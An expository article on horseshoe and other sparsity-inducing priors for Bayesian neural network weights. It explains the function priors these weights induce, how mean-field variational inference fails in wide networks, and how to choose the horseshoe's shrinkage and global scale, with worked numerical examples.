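# Horseshoe and other sparsity-inducing priors on neural network weights, and the functions they produce

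## What does a prior on weights say about functions?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, instead of a single value for each. The prior is that distribution before any data come in, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. The main attraction is a measure of uncertainty, because the predictions spread out where many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well but predict different things. Sparsity-inducing priors hold most weights, or most groups of weights, near zero and let a few stay large. Statisticians developed them for regression with many candidate variables. Researchers hope they will make a neural network with far too many units behave like a small one.

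The Bayesian treatment of neural networks took shape in the 1990s. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), MacKay derived error bars for a network's weights and outputs and a method for comparing models. In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996), Radford Neal argued that a prior on weights has no direct meaning and matters only through the prior on functions that it implies.

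### From weights to a function

A feedforward network passes numbers in one direction, from the inputs through one or more layers of hidden units to the output. With a single input x and one hidden layer of H units, it computes

f(x) = Σₖ vₖ φ(uₖx + bₖ), with k running from 1 to H.

Unit k multiplies the input by an input weight uₖ, adds a bias bₖ, applies a fixed nonlinear function φ (the activation) and multiplies the result by an output weight vₖ. With several inputs, each unit has a separate input weight for each input. Many versions add a constant to the sum over units. Common activations in this literature are the ReLU, φ(a) = max(0, a), and tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The number of hidden units, H, is the width. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) treats a network as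 overparameterised when it has more hidden units than it needs to represent the process behind the data.

The ReLU case is easy to draw. A unit contributes nothing on one side of the point x = −bₖ/uₖ and a straight line on the other, so the whole function consists of straight pieces joined at bends. Reading from left to right, the slope changes by vₖ|uₖ| at each bend. (If uₖ is negative, the unit switches off at the bend instead of on, which is why the absolute value appears.) Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2020), in *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, rewrite networks in terms of these bends and slope changes. Take three units:

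| Unit | Input weight u | Bias b | Output weight v | Bend at x = | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |

For x < −1, only unit 3 is on, and the function falls with slope −0.5 to zero at x = −1. It stays at zero until x = 0, rises with slope 1 to a height of 1 at x = 1, and then falls with slope −1.

Nine numbers determine that curve. Drawing them at random from a prior produces one random curve, called a function sample, and drawing again produces another. A prior on weights, together with a fixed architecture, therefore induces a prior on functions, as Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) note in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*.

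Sahs and colleagues show that if all the weights and biases are independent Gaussians centred on zero, the positions of the bends follow a Cauchy distribution whose width is the standard deviation of the biases divided by that of the input weights. Most bends therefore fall near the origin, but a few land very far out. The change in slope at each bend is, up to sign, a product of two Gaussian numbers, so its density has an infinitely tall peak at zero and roughly exponential tails. Even a Gaussian prior therefore produces many barely visible bends.

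According to Neal's (2012) lecture slides, *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, the standard deviation of the input weights determines how wiggly the functions of a wide network are, and the standard deviation of the biases determines the range of x over which the wiggles occur. The standard deviation of the output weights sets the vertical scale. Because f is a sum of H random terms, its standard deviation grows with √H. Neal compensates by dividing the output weights' standard deviation by √H, which gives 4 for one hidden unit and 0.4 for a hundred. With that scaling, the random functions approach a Gaussian process as the width grows. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

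### Three meanings of "simple"

People who want a simple network may want few active units, because fewer active units mean fewer bends in the function. In the example, setting v₂ to zero removes the bend at x = 1, so the function keeps increasing as x grows.

They may instead want a function that uses few of its inputs. Suppose the example network had a second input, with a weight into each of the three units. The function ignores that input only if all three weights are zero. If the three zeros were elsewhere in the network, the function would still use the input, so the position of the zeros matters as well as their number.

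Or they may want smoothness, meaning small slopes and no jumps. Sahs and colleagues measure roughness by summing the squared slope changes, which gives 1 + 4 + 0.25 = 5.25 for the example.

A function can do well on one of these properties and very badly on another. Consider two networks that climb from 0 to 1. The first has two active units, which change the slope by +100 at x = 0 and −100 at x = 0.01. The result is almost a jump, with a roughness of 20,000. The second has a hundred active units with bends spaced evenly between 0 and 1. The first fifty each add 0.04 to the slope and the other fifty each subtract 0.04, which produces a gentle S with a maximum slope of 2 and a roughness of 0.16. The steep function uses one-fiftieth as many units but is more than a hundred thousand times rougher. The number of inputs a function uses is a separate property, since a single unit with nonzero weights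 on a thousand inputs has only one crease but depends on all of them.

When a prior makes most weights small, the functions the network produces still depend on which weights are small together and how large the remaining weights can get.

### From prior to posterior

Write w for all the weights and biases together and D for the data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

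Here p(w) is the prior, and the likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the observed outputs if the network with weights w were the true one. Their product is large for networks that "fit the data well and are a priori probable" (*Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2025).

The three-unit network shows how the posterior trades sparsity against fit to the data. If we observe y = 0.8 at x = 1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, the network in the table outputs 1 and misses by one standard deviation. A sparser copy with v₁ = 0 outputs 0 and misses by four. The likelihood of the full network is therefore about 1,800 (e^7.5) times that of the sparser one. Even if a sparsity-inducing prior gave the sparser copy ten times the density of the full network, the full network would have about 180 times the posterior density after this one observation. If the observation were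 0.5, halfway between the two outputs, the likelihoods would be equal, and the sparser copy would keep its tenfold advantage from the prior.

To predict the output at a new input, the Bayesian does not pick a winner. The prediction averages over all networks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, w) p(w | D) dw.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a realistic network. In practice, one draws weight vectors from the posterior, runs each resulting network on x*, and averages the outputs. Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, contrasts this averaging with standard maximum-likelihood training, which keeps only the best-fitting weight vector.

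The denominator p(D), the evidence, is the likelihood of the data averaged over networks drawn from the prior. A prior spread over a wide range of functions puts little probability near any particular data set, so its evidence tends to be low. MacKay saw this as an automatic Occam's razor that penalizes models more flexible than the data require.

### The Gaussian prior and weight decay

By far the most common choice for p(w) is an independent Gaussian on every weight, with mean zero and a shared standard deviation τ. *Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors* (Ghosh, Yao and Doshi-Velez, 2019) traces its use from MacKay's and Neal's early work to recent systems. The reasons for using it are largely practical. Arnstad and colleagues observe that people find it hard to state beliefs about thousands of interacting weights, so they choose the simplest prior, which is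 easy to sample from and has a reputation for being uninformative. Fortuin also reports, without endorsing it, the more principled argument that the modeller's assumptions belong in the architecture and a standard Gaussian on the weights is good enough.

It helped that the Gaussian prior matched something engineers already did. Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule turns the search for the most probable weights into a minimisation of

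−log p(D | w) + (1/2τ²) Σ w²,

where the sum runs over all the weights. The left-hand term measures misfit. The other is the penalty known as weight decay, so called because each step of gradient descent on it shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion. A narrow prior means strong decay: at τ = 1 the coefficient on the squared weights is 0.5, and at τ = 0.1 it is 50. The prior should not be confused with the random numbers from which ordinary training starts. As *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, an initialiser only sets the starting values, and training can carry the weights well outside its range. A prior goes on pulling throughout.

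At the best fit, weight decay's penalty on squared weights amounts to a penalty on the function's absolute slope changes, provided the biases are not penalised. Unit 2 of the example has u = 2 and v = −1, so half the sum of their squares is 2.5. Changing the weights to u = √2, b = −√2 and v = −√2 leaves the function unchanged and lowers that figure to 2, the size of the unit's slope change. It can go no lower, because ½(u² + v²) is never less than |uv|. Kobialka and colleagues use this inequality to show that the penalty favours "balanced" units, whose input and output weights are equal in size. Penalties on absolute values tend to push some terms to exactly zero. A Gaussian prior can therefore produce some sparsity, but only at the single best fit, because weights drawn from the Gaussian posterior are never exactly zero.

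A small example in Lee's *Priors for Neural Networks* shows how much the prior matters for the fitted curve. Lee modelled ground-level ozone as a function of the day of the year under five different priors. The weight-decay prior gave a very smooth average curve, while two priors meant to be noninformative gave curves that followed more of the variation in the data. However, Lee chose the prior scales for illustration, and the weight-decay prior alone can give anything from a horizontal line at the mean of the data to no shrinkage, depending on its width. The curves therefore differ partly because the scales differ, a problem that affects most comparisons of priors. The Gaussian prior is limited by using one scale for all the weights. The horseshoe adds a separate random scale for each weight or group, so a few can be large while the rest stay small.

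### Why single weights are hard to read

It is hard to tell which weights matter by inspecting the posterior weight by weight, because different weight settings can give the same function. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. In a ReLU network, so does multiplying a unit's input weight and bias by ten and dividing its output weight by ten. Flipping the signs of a tanh unit's input weight, bias and output weight also has no effect, so a tanh network with three units has 48 equivalent settings (six orderings times eight sign patterns). Lee cites an example by Robinson of two fitted three-unit networks with very similar curves and completely different weights.

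Kobialka and colleagues analyze an extreme case, a network with no activation or biases, f(x) = Σₖ vₖuₖx. With H hidden units it has 2H weights, but it can represent only a straight line through the origin, with slope β = Σₖ vₖuₖ. Even if the data determine β exactly, each weight still has a posterior mean of zero, because flipping the signs of vₖ and uₖ together leaves the function unchanged. As H grows, the variance of each weight approaches that of the prior. The effect of the data appears in the relation between the weights, where each pair (uₖ, vₖ) has covariance β/H, which is only 0.01 for a slope of 1 and a hundred units. They found much the same in ReLU networks, using up to ten million posterior samples. As the networks grew, the distributions of single weights came to resemble the prior, most clearly in the middle layers, but an intricate pattern of correlations remained. A histogram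 of one weight that looks like the prior is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned nothing.

Some researchers have concluded that priors should be specified directly on functions. Fortuin remarks that people usually have better intuitions about functions than about parameters. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) describes a method that adjusts both the weight priors and the activations until the network's function samples resemble those of a chosen Gaussian process. Sparsity-inducing priors are defined on the weights, so anyone who uses them has to sample functions from the network to see what the prior produces.

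After training, those samples also depend on how one computes the posterior. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate takes the least computation. It is the single most probable weight vector, which training with weight decay already finds, and it carries no information about uncertainty. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Neal applied to neural networks in the early 1990s under the name hybrid Monte Carlo, treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape where lower ground has higher posterior probability. It gives the ball random pushes and records its positions, which in the long run are samples from the true posterior. Variational inference, in the version that Ghosh and colleagues use, replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, often independent Gaussians. It is usually much faster than sampling, but independent distributions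 cannot represent correlations between weights.

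## Why do Gaussian priors struggle in oversized networks?

If every weight and bias has a Gaussian prior with variance 1, a wider network tends to produce functions with larger values. Take a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer. At x = 1, the input to a hidden unit's activation is the unit's weight plus its bias, which has variance 2. The ReLU sets this to zero half the time, so the unit's output has a mean square of 1. Multiplying that output by a weight of variance 1 gives a contribution of variance 1, and the sum of H independent contributions has variance H. The standard deviation of f(1) is therefore about 3 with 10 units, 10 with 100 and 32 with 1,000. With 1,000 units, only about one in forty functions drawn from the prior lies between −1 and 1 at that point.

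Ghosh and colleagues point out that the covariance between the function's values at two inputs also grows in proportion to H, so their correlation stays the same. Widening the network stretches the random functions vertically, which makes their slopes steeper but doesn't add wiggles.

Neal's scaling, here an output-weight variance of 1/H, keeps the standard deviation of f(1) at 1 for any width. In *Priors for Infinite Networks*, Neal (1994) concluded that with such scaling, a network's size need not be limited to avoid overfitting. But he also objected that every unit in a very wide network of this kind contributes negligibly, so no unit can represent a feature (a pattern in the data that one unit picks out and the output depends on).

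The inequality behind weight decay shows roughly how strongly the scaled prior discourages such a unit. Apart from a constant, the negative log density of a unit's input and output weights is ½(u² + Hv²), which is never less than √H|uv|. Changing the slope by 1 at a single bend therefore adds at least 1 to the negative log density when H = 1, 10 when H = 100 and about 32 when H = 1,000. It is far more probable that many units each change the slope a little. *Beyond NNGP (2026)* describes the infinite-width limit as one where feature learning disappears and Bayesian inference reduces to kernel regression. Each prediction is then a weighted combination of the observed outputs, and the weights come from a measure of input similarity that the prior fixes in advance.

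### A sine curve with too many units

Ghosh and colleagues tested what happens without Neal's scaling. They fitted ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units to 20, 100 or 200 noisy observations of sin(x), giving every weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1. They used fully factorised variational inference, with an independent Gaussian for each weight. They trained each network from thirty random starting points and kept the solution with the best variational objective, so a poor fit is less likely to be due to an unlucky optimisation run.

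For a given number of observations, the predictions became more uncertain as the network grew. With enough units and few enough data, the predictions reverted to those of the prior. The researchers also computed the 2-Wasserstein distance between each weight's fitted Gaussian and its prior. For a fitted mean m and standard deviation s, this distance is √(m² + (s − 1)²), which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The distances shrank with more units and grew with more data. On a cubic curve with 100 training points, the test likelihood of the Gaussian networks similarly dropped significantly with size. A horseshoe network with 1,000 units underfitted the sine data much less.

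The wide networks here did badly on both the training data and new data, and their error bands were too broad. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network follows the noise in the training data and so does well on those data but badly on new ones. As Ghosh and colleagues put it, the more expressive model needs more data before its posterior concentrates.

### What the variational objective rewards

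Variational inference chooses the approximation q that maximises

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p).

The first term is the average log-likelihood of the data over networks drawn from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, a measure of how far q has moved away from it. With independent Gaussians and a prior variance of 1, the divergence is a sum over weights:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

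The likelihood term is a sum over the n observations, while the penalty has one term for each weight or bias. A network with one input, H hidden units and an output bias has 3H + 1 weights and biases, so with 1,000 hidden units and 20 observations, the penalty has 3,001 terms and the likelihood has 20. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that when the weights far outnumber the observations, the penalty dominates and pushes q back to the prior.

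A weight that stays at its prior incurs no penalty, so the number of weights alone does not determine the total penalty. If ten units fit the sine curve and the other 990 stay at their prior, those 990 incur no penalty but still add random contributions to the output. Reducing these contributions requires narrowing the distributions of the units' output weights, and each narrowed weight adds to the penalty.

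For a rough calculation of how the balance shifts, suppose q keeps every output weight centred on zero but narrows its distribution until the standard deviation of f(1) is 0.32, about that of the noise in the sine data. Ghosh and colleagues also estimated the noise level, so a higher noise estimate can account for a large misfit. Cutting the spread by a factor r then raises the log-likelihood by at most ln r per observation.

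| Hidden units | Prior spread of f(1) | Penalty for quietening all units | Largest gain, 20 points | Largest gain, 100 points | Largest gain, 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 18 | 46 | 230 | 461 |
| 100 | 10 | 295 | 69 | 345 | 691 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 4,105 | 92 | 461 | 921 |

With 10 units, quietening is worthwhile at every sample size. With 100 units, it takes about 100 observations to become worthwhile, and with 1,000 units, even 200 are far too few. In this simplified account, the best compromise for 1,000 units and 200 observations reduces each output weight's standard deviation from 1 to only about 0.89.

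Estimating the noise level matters a good deal here. If the noise variance were fixed at its true value of 0.1, leaving 1,000 units at the prior would lower the log-likelihood by about 5,000 for each observation at x = 1. Quietening them would then improve the fit by far more than the penalty. The reversion in the sine runs therefore probably occurs in part because the model can treat the misfit as noise.

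### The same prior with a better posterior

Neal's scaling removes the growing spread, but the factorised (or "mean-field") approximation can still fail to fit the data in wide networks. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves this for networks of any depth with Gaussian noise and an odd activation, one for which φ(−a) = −φ(a), such as tanh. As the width goes to infinity with the data held fixed, the predictions of the best factorised approximation converge to those of the prior. The exact posterior of the same network converges to a Gaussian-process posterior, which depends on the data. Since the prior is the same in both cases, the approximation must be responsible for the difference.

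In the linear network from the previous section, the exact posterior represents the slope β entirely through small covariances between paired input and output weights. A factorised approximation sets these covariances to zero, so it can produce a slope only by moving the means of the weights. Under the scaled prior, the KL penalty for a slope of β is then at least √H|β|. The gain in log-likelihood from fitting the data has a limit that does not grow with H, so beyond some width the penalty exceeds the gain.

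Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, calculated the width above which the best factorised approximation to a linear network's posterior has a mean slope of exactly zero. For 20 observations of a single input with mean square 1, a noise variance of 1 and a least-squares slope of 1, that width is 400 hidden units. Moving the slope from zero to a small value w improves the fit by at most 20w but adds a penalty of at least √H·w, where H is the number of hidden units, so the penalty outweighs the improvement once H exceeds 400. The exact posterior mean in the wide limit is 20/21, or about 0.95. Even below the threshold, the approximation gives nonzero mean weights to at most one hidden unit.

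For nonlinear networks with one hidden layer of width H, Coker and colleagues show that the mean prediction under the approximate posterior q can differ from that under the prior p by at most a constant times KL(q ‖ p)/√H. This divergence is also bounded, because the prior is one of the candidate approximations and the best candidate must score at least as well. The bound on the divergence grows with the number of observations but not with the width, so the difference in mean predictions shrinks to zero as H increases.

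The bounds are loose, and for one hidden layer they guarantee convergence only if the width grows faster than n². In the experiments, the effect appeared at much smaller widths. With two observations, whose values were −1 and 1, networks of more than about 1,000 units had mean predictions within roughly 0.01 of zero.

The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, including the ones fitted to the sine curve. A ReLU unit's output has a positive average, so raising the mean of every output weight by its prior standard deviation divided by √H changes the mean function while adding only ½ to the total KL divergence from the prior, whatever the width H. Coker and colleagues built a data set that lies along such a function, and a ReLU network with about four million units fit it. On the other data sets they tried, it was unclear whether the ReLU networks were converging to the prior, but the fit still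 tended to get worse with width.

Sampling is a further check because it does not force the weights to be independent. Kobialka and colleagues looked for signs that large networks with Gaussian priors ignore the data and found none in their samples. They attribute the prior-like appearance of single weights to the many directions in which the weights can change without changing the fit. Along those directions, the posterior is as wide as the prior. The Wasserstein distances in the sine experiment are stronger evidence that a network ignores the data than prior-like weights in an exact posterior would be, because a factorised approximation has no correlations between weights. If every weight in it matches its prior, the predictions must match those of the prior too.

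### Overpruning

Factorised inference can also underfit by switching units off. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) fitted a network with 50 tanh units to the Boston Housing data, which have 506 observations and 13 inputs. In 39 of the units, the posterior for the output weight concentrated tightly near zero, and the posteriors for the incoming weights matched the prior. The fit to both the training and test data improved early in training and then got somewhat worse, even though the variational objective kept improving. The worsening fit to the training data is a sign of underfitting.

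This again happens because of the penalty. Once a unit's output weight is zero, its incoming weights no longer affect the predictions, so they can return to the prior, where they incur no penalty. In the housing network, fixing one output weight at zero frees 13 input weights and a bias to do this. The result can look like the sparsity a horseshoe prior is meant to produce, even though the prior here was Gaussian.

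Trippe and Turner tested whether the optimiser caused units to switch off. They generated data from a 50-unit network with weights drawn from the prior, then started the approximation at those weights with little uncertainty. Many units still switched off, though fewer when there were more data. The fitted functions consisted of a few steps, one for each surviving tanh unit. With only five observations, a correct posterior would have high uncertainty for most output weights, but the approximation concentrated them tightly around zero.

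They also compared three families of Gaussian approximation on six small regression data sets. The simplest fixed the variances, the next (the factorised one) learned a separate variance for each weight, and the most flexible allowed correlations within each layer. The simplest most consistently predicted well. The most flexible generally did worse than the factorised one, which suggests that a somewhat richer approximation does not always improve predictions. However, they could not use the same technique for reducing gradient noise in the most flexible version, which may explain part of the gap.

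Their table includes earlier results from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which had a better test likelihood than the factorised approximation on four of the six data sets and a worse one on the other two. Since sampling does not always predict better at this size, the case against factorised inference rests more on the proofs for wide networks and on the test with known weights.

### Reducing the penalty

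If the penalty is too strong, an obvious response is to give it less weight relative to the likelihood. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2025) did this for an image classifier with more than a million parameters and only 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. It used an even simpler approximation than the factorised one, with a single variance shared by all the weights. The standard objective gave a test accuracy of 28.6%. Multiplying the likelihood term by the number of parameters divided by the number of observations raised it to 87.3%.

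The improvement in accuracy is large, but the altered objective no longer targets the original posterior. It is equivalent to counting every image more than a thousand times, which makes the resulting uncertainty hard to interpret. Zhang and Randrianarisoa studied this trade-off in wide linear networks of width H. If the weight on the penalty falls in proportion to 1/√H, with the right constant, the mean prediction agrees with the exact posterior but the variance stays at its prior value. If the weight falls in proportion to 1/H, the variance can match the exact posterior, but the mean becomes the least-squares prediction, with no shrinkage. In their simulation that prediction was 2.05, about twice the correct value of 1.03. They proved that no schedule in which the weight is a constant times a power of the width recovers both the mean and the variance. Whether the same holds for nonlinear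 networks is an open question.

### What remains the prior's fault

The reversion to the prior is mainly a failure of factorised inference, but the unscaled Gaussian prior would still cause harm under exact inference. In a wide network that behaves like a Gaussian process, multiplying the prior variance by 100 leaves the mean prediction through noise-free data unchanged but makes the error bands between the data points ten times as wide. Going from 10 to 1,000 units with unit-variance weights has roughly the same effect.

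Neal's scaling prevents the inflation by making every unit's contribution small, which also prevents any unit from representing a feature. Any variance shared by all the output weights involves the same trade-off. In a network with a thousand units, a variance of 1 lets one unit visibly affect the function, but the units' combined effect swamps a small data set. A variance of 1/1,000 keeps the sum at a sensible size but makes it extremely improbable that any one unit has a large effect.

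## How does the horseshoe shrink most weights and spare a few?

The horseshoe gives each weight its own random scale, which avoids the trade-off that comes with a shared variance. Carvalho, Polson and Scott presented the prior in *Handling Sparsity via the Horseshoe* (2009) and worked out its properties in *The horseshoe estimator for sparse signals* (2010). The prior is easiest to understand in linear regression, where most of the relevant quantities have exact formulas.

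A linear regression predicts y as Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, with j running from 1 to D. (D now stands for the number of inputs, not for the data.) Statisticians call the weights coefficients. The horseshoe prior on them is

wⱼ | λⱼ, τ ~ N(0, τ²λⱼ²), with λⱼ ~ C⁺(0, 1).

Each coefficient is Gaussian given its scale, which is the product of a global scale τ shared by all the coefficients and a local scale λⱼ specific to that coefficient. C⁺(0, 1) is the standard half-Cauchy distribution, with density 2/(π(1 + λ²)) for positive λ. Half of its draws are below 1, about 6% are below 0.1, and about 6% are above 10. Its tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite.

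Bhadra, Datta and colleagues (2019), in *Horseshoe Regularization for Machine Learning in Complex and Deep Models*, use the James–Stein estimator to explain the need for local scales. The estimator multiplies every observation by the same factor, so it cannot remove the noise without also shrinking the few real effects. If a few of n coefficients are large, the rest are zero and the squares of all n add up to n, the estimator's expected total squared error is at least n/2. Setting every observation with magnitude below √(2 ln n) to zero reduces the error to the order of √(ln n). With a thousand coefficients, the James–Stein error is at least 500, while the error after zeroing small observations is in the single digits, up to a constant.

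### The shape of the prior

Averaging over λ gives the density of a single coefficient. It has no simple formula, but for τ = 1 Carvalho and colleagues proved that it lies between two curves:

(K/2) ln(1 + 4/w²) < p(w) < K ln(1 + 2/w²), where K = 1/√(2π³) ≈ 0.127.

Both curves go to infinity as w approaches zero, so the density has an infinitely tall peak there. For large w, both approach 0.25/w², which is about 80% of the density of a standard Cauchy distribution. At w = 10 the horseshoe density is 0.0025. A Laplace density with scale 1, which falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, is about 0.00002 there, and a standard Gaussian is about 10⁻²².

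The horseshoe density is infinite at zero, but the peak is thin because the density grows only logarithmically there. With τ = 1, about 17% of coefficients drawn from the horseshoe fall within 0.1 of zero, roughly twice the 8% for a standard Gaussian. About 5% fall beyond ±10, compared with almost none for the Gaussian.

### The shrinkage factor

Whether a coefficient counts as tiny depends on how precisely the data measure it. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and standardised, meaning that each has mean 0 and variance 1. The least-squares estimate ŵⱼ then equals the true coefficient plus an error of variance σ²/n. Combining it with a Gaussian prior of variance τ²λⱼ² gives a posterior mean of

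[τ²λⱼ² / (τ²λⱼ² + σ²/n)] ŵⱼ = (1 − κⱼ) ŵⱼ,

where

κⱼ = 1/(1 + z²λⱼ²) and z = τ√n/σ.

The shrinkage factor κⱼ is the fraction of the estimate that the prior removes. It depends on the local scale and on z, the global scale divided by the standard error of a least-squares coefficient. When z = 1, the prior removes 99% of the estimate if the local scale is 0.1, half if it is 1, and 1% if it is 10.

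Since λⱼ is random, κⱼ is random too. Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, give its density for fixed τ and σ:

p(κ) = (1/π) · z/((z² − 1)κ + 1) · 1/√(κ(1 − κ)).

Its mean is 1/(1 + z) and its variance is z/(2(1 + z)²). At z = 1 the middle factor equals 1, so the distribution is Beta(1/2, 1/2). The horseshoe prior is named after the U shape of this distribution, which has infinite peaks at 0 and 1.

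A half-Cauchy number is the tangent of an angle drawn uniformly between 0° and 90°, so at z = 1, κ is the squared cosine of that angle. The squared cosine changes slowly near 0° and 90° and quickly in between, which gives the distribution of κ its U shape. Only angles between 30° and 60°, a third of the range, give a κ between 1/4 and 3/4. About a fifth of the coefficients have κ above 0.9 and another fifth have κ below 0.1.

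Changing z tilts the U to one side. The following table assumes 1,000 inputs, 100 observations and σ = 1.

| Global scale τ | z | Mean κ | Share with κ above 0.9 | Share with κ below 0.1 | Expected sum of 1 − κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 98% | 0.2% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 81% | 2% | 91 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 20% | 20% | 500 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.09 | 2% | 81% | 909 |

Every row uses the same half-Cauchy distribution for the local scales. This distribution pushes κ towards 0 or 1, and the global scale determines how many coefficients end up near each value.

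### Large coefficients under a Laplace prior

The Laplace prior is a natural alternative, since the most probable coefficients under it are those of the lasso, the standard non-Bayesian method for sparse regression. Its drawback is that it shrinks large coefficients too. Take a single observation y of a coefficient, with noise of standard deviation 1. Carvalho and colleagues use the identity

E(w | y) = y + d/dy ln m(y),

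where m(y) is the probability density of y averaged over the prior. Under a Laplace prior with standard deviation τ, m falls exponentially for large y, so its logarithm has a constant slope and the estimate stays about √2/τ below y however large y is. Under the horseshoe, m falls like 1/y² and the gap shrinks to about 2/y.

For y = 10 and τ = 0.5, a Gaussian prior gives an estimate of 2.0, a Laplace prior 7.2 and the horseshoe 9.8. Increasing τ would reduce the Laplace prior's bias but would also leave more noise in the coefficients that should be zero.

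Carvalho and colleagues tested the horseshoe on simulated data, drawing the nonzero coefficients from Student-t distributions. With 5% of the coefficients nonzero and very heavy tails, the average total squared error was 250 without shrinkage, 171 with the Laplace prior and 32 with the horseshoe. With half the coefficients nonzero and lighter tails, the errors were 251, 235 and 244. The horseshoe's advantage thus depended on most coefficients being zero or a few being very large.

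The horseshoe's posterior mean contains no exact zeros, unlike the lasso estimate. Carvalho and colleagues defend this by comparing the posterior mean to an average over models with different sets of zeros, which usually predicts better than a single chosen model. Anyone who wants a smaller model still has to decide which coefficients to delete.

### Counting active coefficients

Adding up 1 − κ over all the coefficients gives the effective number of parameters:

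m_eff = Σⱼ (1 − κⱼ).

A coefficient that the prior leaves alone adds 1, and a coefficient that it shrinks to zero adds nothing. Piironen and Vehtari first derived its relation to the global scale in *On the Hyperprior Choice for the Global Shrinkage Parameter* (2016). Since the mean of 1 − κ is z/(1 + z), the prior expectation is

E(m_eff) = D z/(1 + z).

If we expect p₀ of the D coefficients to matter, setting this equal to p₀ gives z = p₀/(D − p₀), and therefore

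τ₀ = p₀/(D − p₀) · σ/√n.

With D = 1,000, p₀ = 10, n = 100 and σ = 1, the rule gives τ₀ = (10/990) × (1/10), or about 0.001. The effective number of nonzero weights then has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.2. The seemingly neutral choice τ = 1 gives a mean of about 909.

The effective number counts each coefficient by the fraction of its least-squares estimate that it keeps. At τ₀ in this example, only about six of the thousand coefficients are expected to keep more than half of their estimate, and only two to keep more than 90%. Many small contributions make up the rest of the 10. The effective number better approximates the number of active coefficients when nearly every κ is close to 0 or 1.

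Under the same rule, a fixed τ implies a different number of active coefficients for different data sets. If τ stays at 0.001 while n rises from 100 to 10,000, the expected number rises from 10 to 91. Reducing the noise by a factor of ten has the same effect. Piironen and Vehtari demonstrated the problem by multiplying a set of observations by 0.1. With τ proportional to σ, the estimates were practically unchanged apart from the scale, but with a fixed τ they became clearly worse. The units of the inputs also matter, because if an input varies on a larger scale, its coefficient is shrunk less. People therefore normally standardise the inputs first.

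Theoretical results support centring the prior on the right count. In the simpler problem of estimating n separate means from one noisy observation each, van der Pas, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2014) proved in *The Horseshoe Estimator* that the best τ is, up to a logarithmic factor, the proportion of nonzero means. Piironen and Vehtari show that their rule reduces to this proportion in that problem when the guess p₀ is correct and nonzero means are rare.

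### How much can the data correct a poor global scale?

One can give τ its own prior and infer it from the data rather than fix it in advance. Carvalho and colleagues did this with a half-Cauchy prior whose scale was the noise level. In one test, they mixed ten true signals, with sizes from 0.5 to 5 noise standard deviations, into growing numbers of pure-noise observations. The signal of size 3 kept 62% of its observed value among 100 noise observations but only 3% among 10,000. The stronger shrinkage is sensible because 10,000 noise observations include many of size 3 by chance. Under a spike-and-slab prior, which sets each coefficient exactly to zero with some probability, the posterior probability that this signal was real fell similarly, from 69% to 3%.

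That test had one observation for each coefficient and no correlations between them. The default C⁺(0, 1) prior on τ can fail when the data contain less information about τ. With 1,000 inputs, 100 observations and σ = 1, the expected number of active coefficients exceeds 500 for any τ above 0.1, and the prior puts 94% of its probability on such values. Piironen and Vehtari used this default in a classifier for an ovarian cancer data set with 54 observations and 1,536 inputs. The posterior for τ hardly differed from the prior, and the fitted coefficients were implausibly large. They suggest correlation between inputs as a possible reason. One apparently relevant input had a correlation of at least 0.5, in absolute value, with 314 others, so models with very different numbers of active inputs could fit about equally well.

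They recommend τ ~ C⁺(0, τ₀²), a half-Cauchy prior with scale τ₀. Half of its probability lies below τ₀, but its heavy tail allows much larger values of τ if the data indicate that the guess was too low. For classification, they replace σ with an approximate value, which is 2 when the two classes are equally common. On four cancer data sets with 1,536 to 7,129 inputs, any guess p₀ between 1 and the number of observations gave the original horseshoe better predictions and shorter computing times than the default did.

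Fixing τ at τ₀ is riskier. Piironen and Vehtari simulated 400 observations with unit noise, 20 of which contained a signal, all of the same size. Fixing τ from the true number of signals gave a much better estimate than either half-Cauchy prior when the signals had size 6, but the worst estimate when they had size 4. At size 4, some pure-noise observations were as large as the signals, and a prior that allowed for about 20 active coefficients in total shrank the real ones too much.

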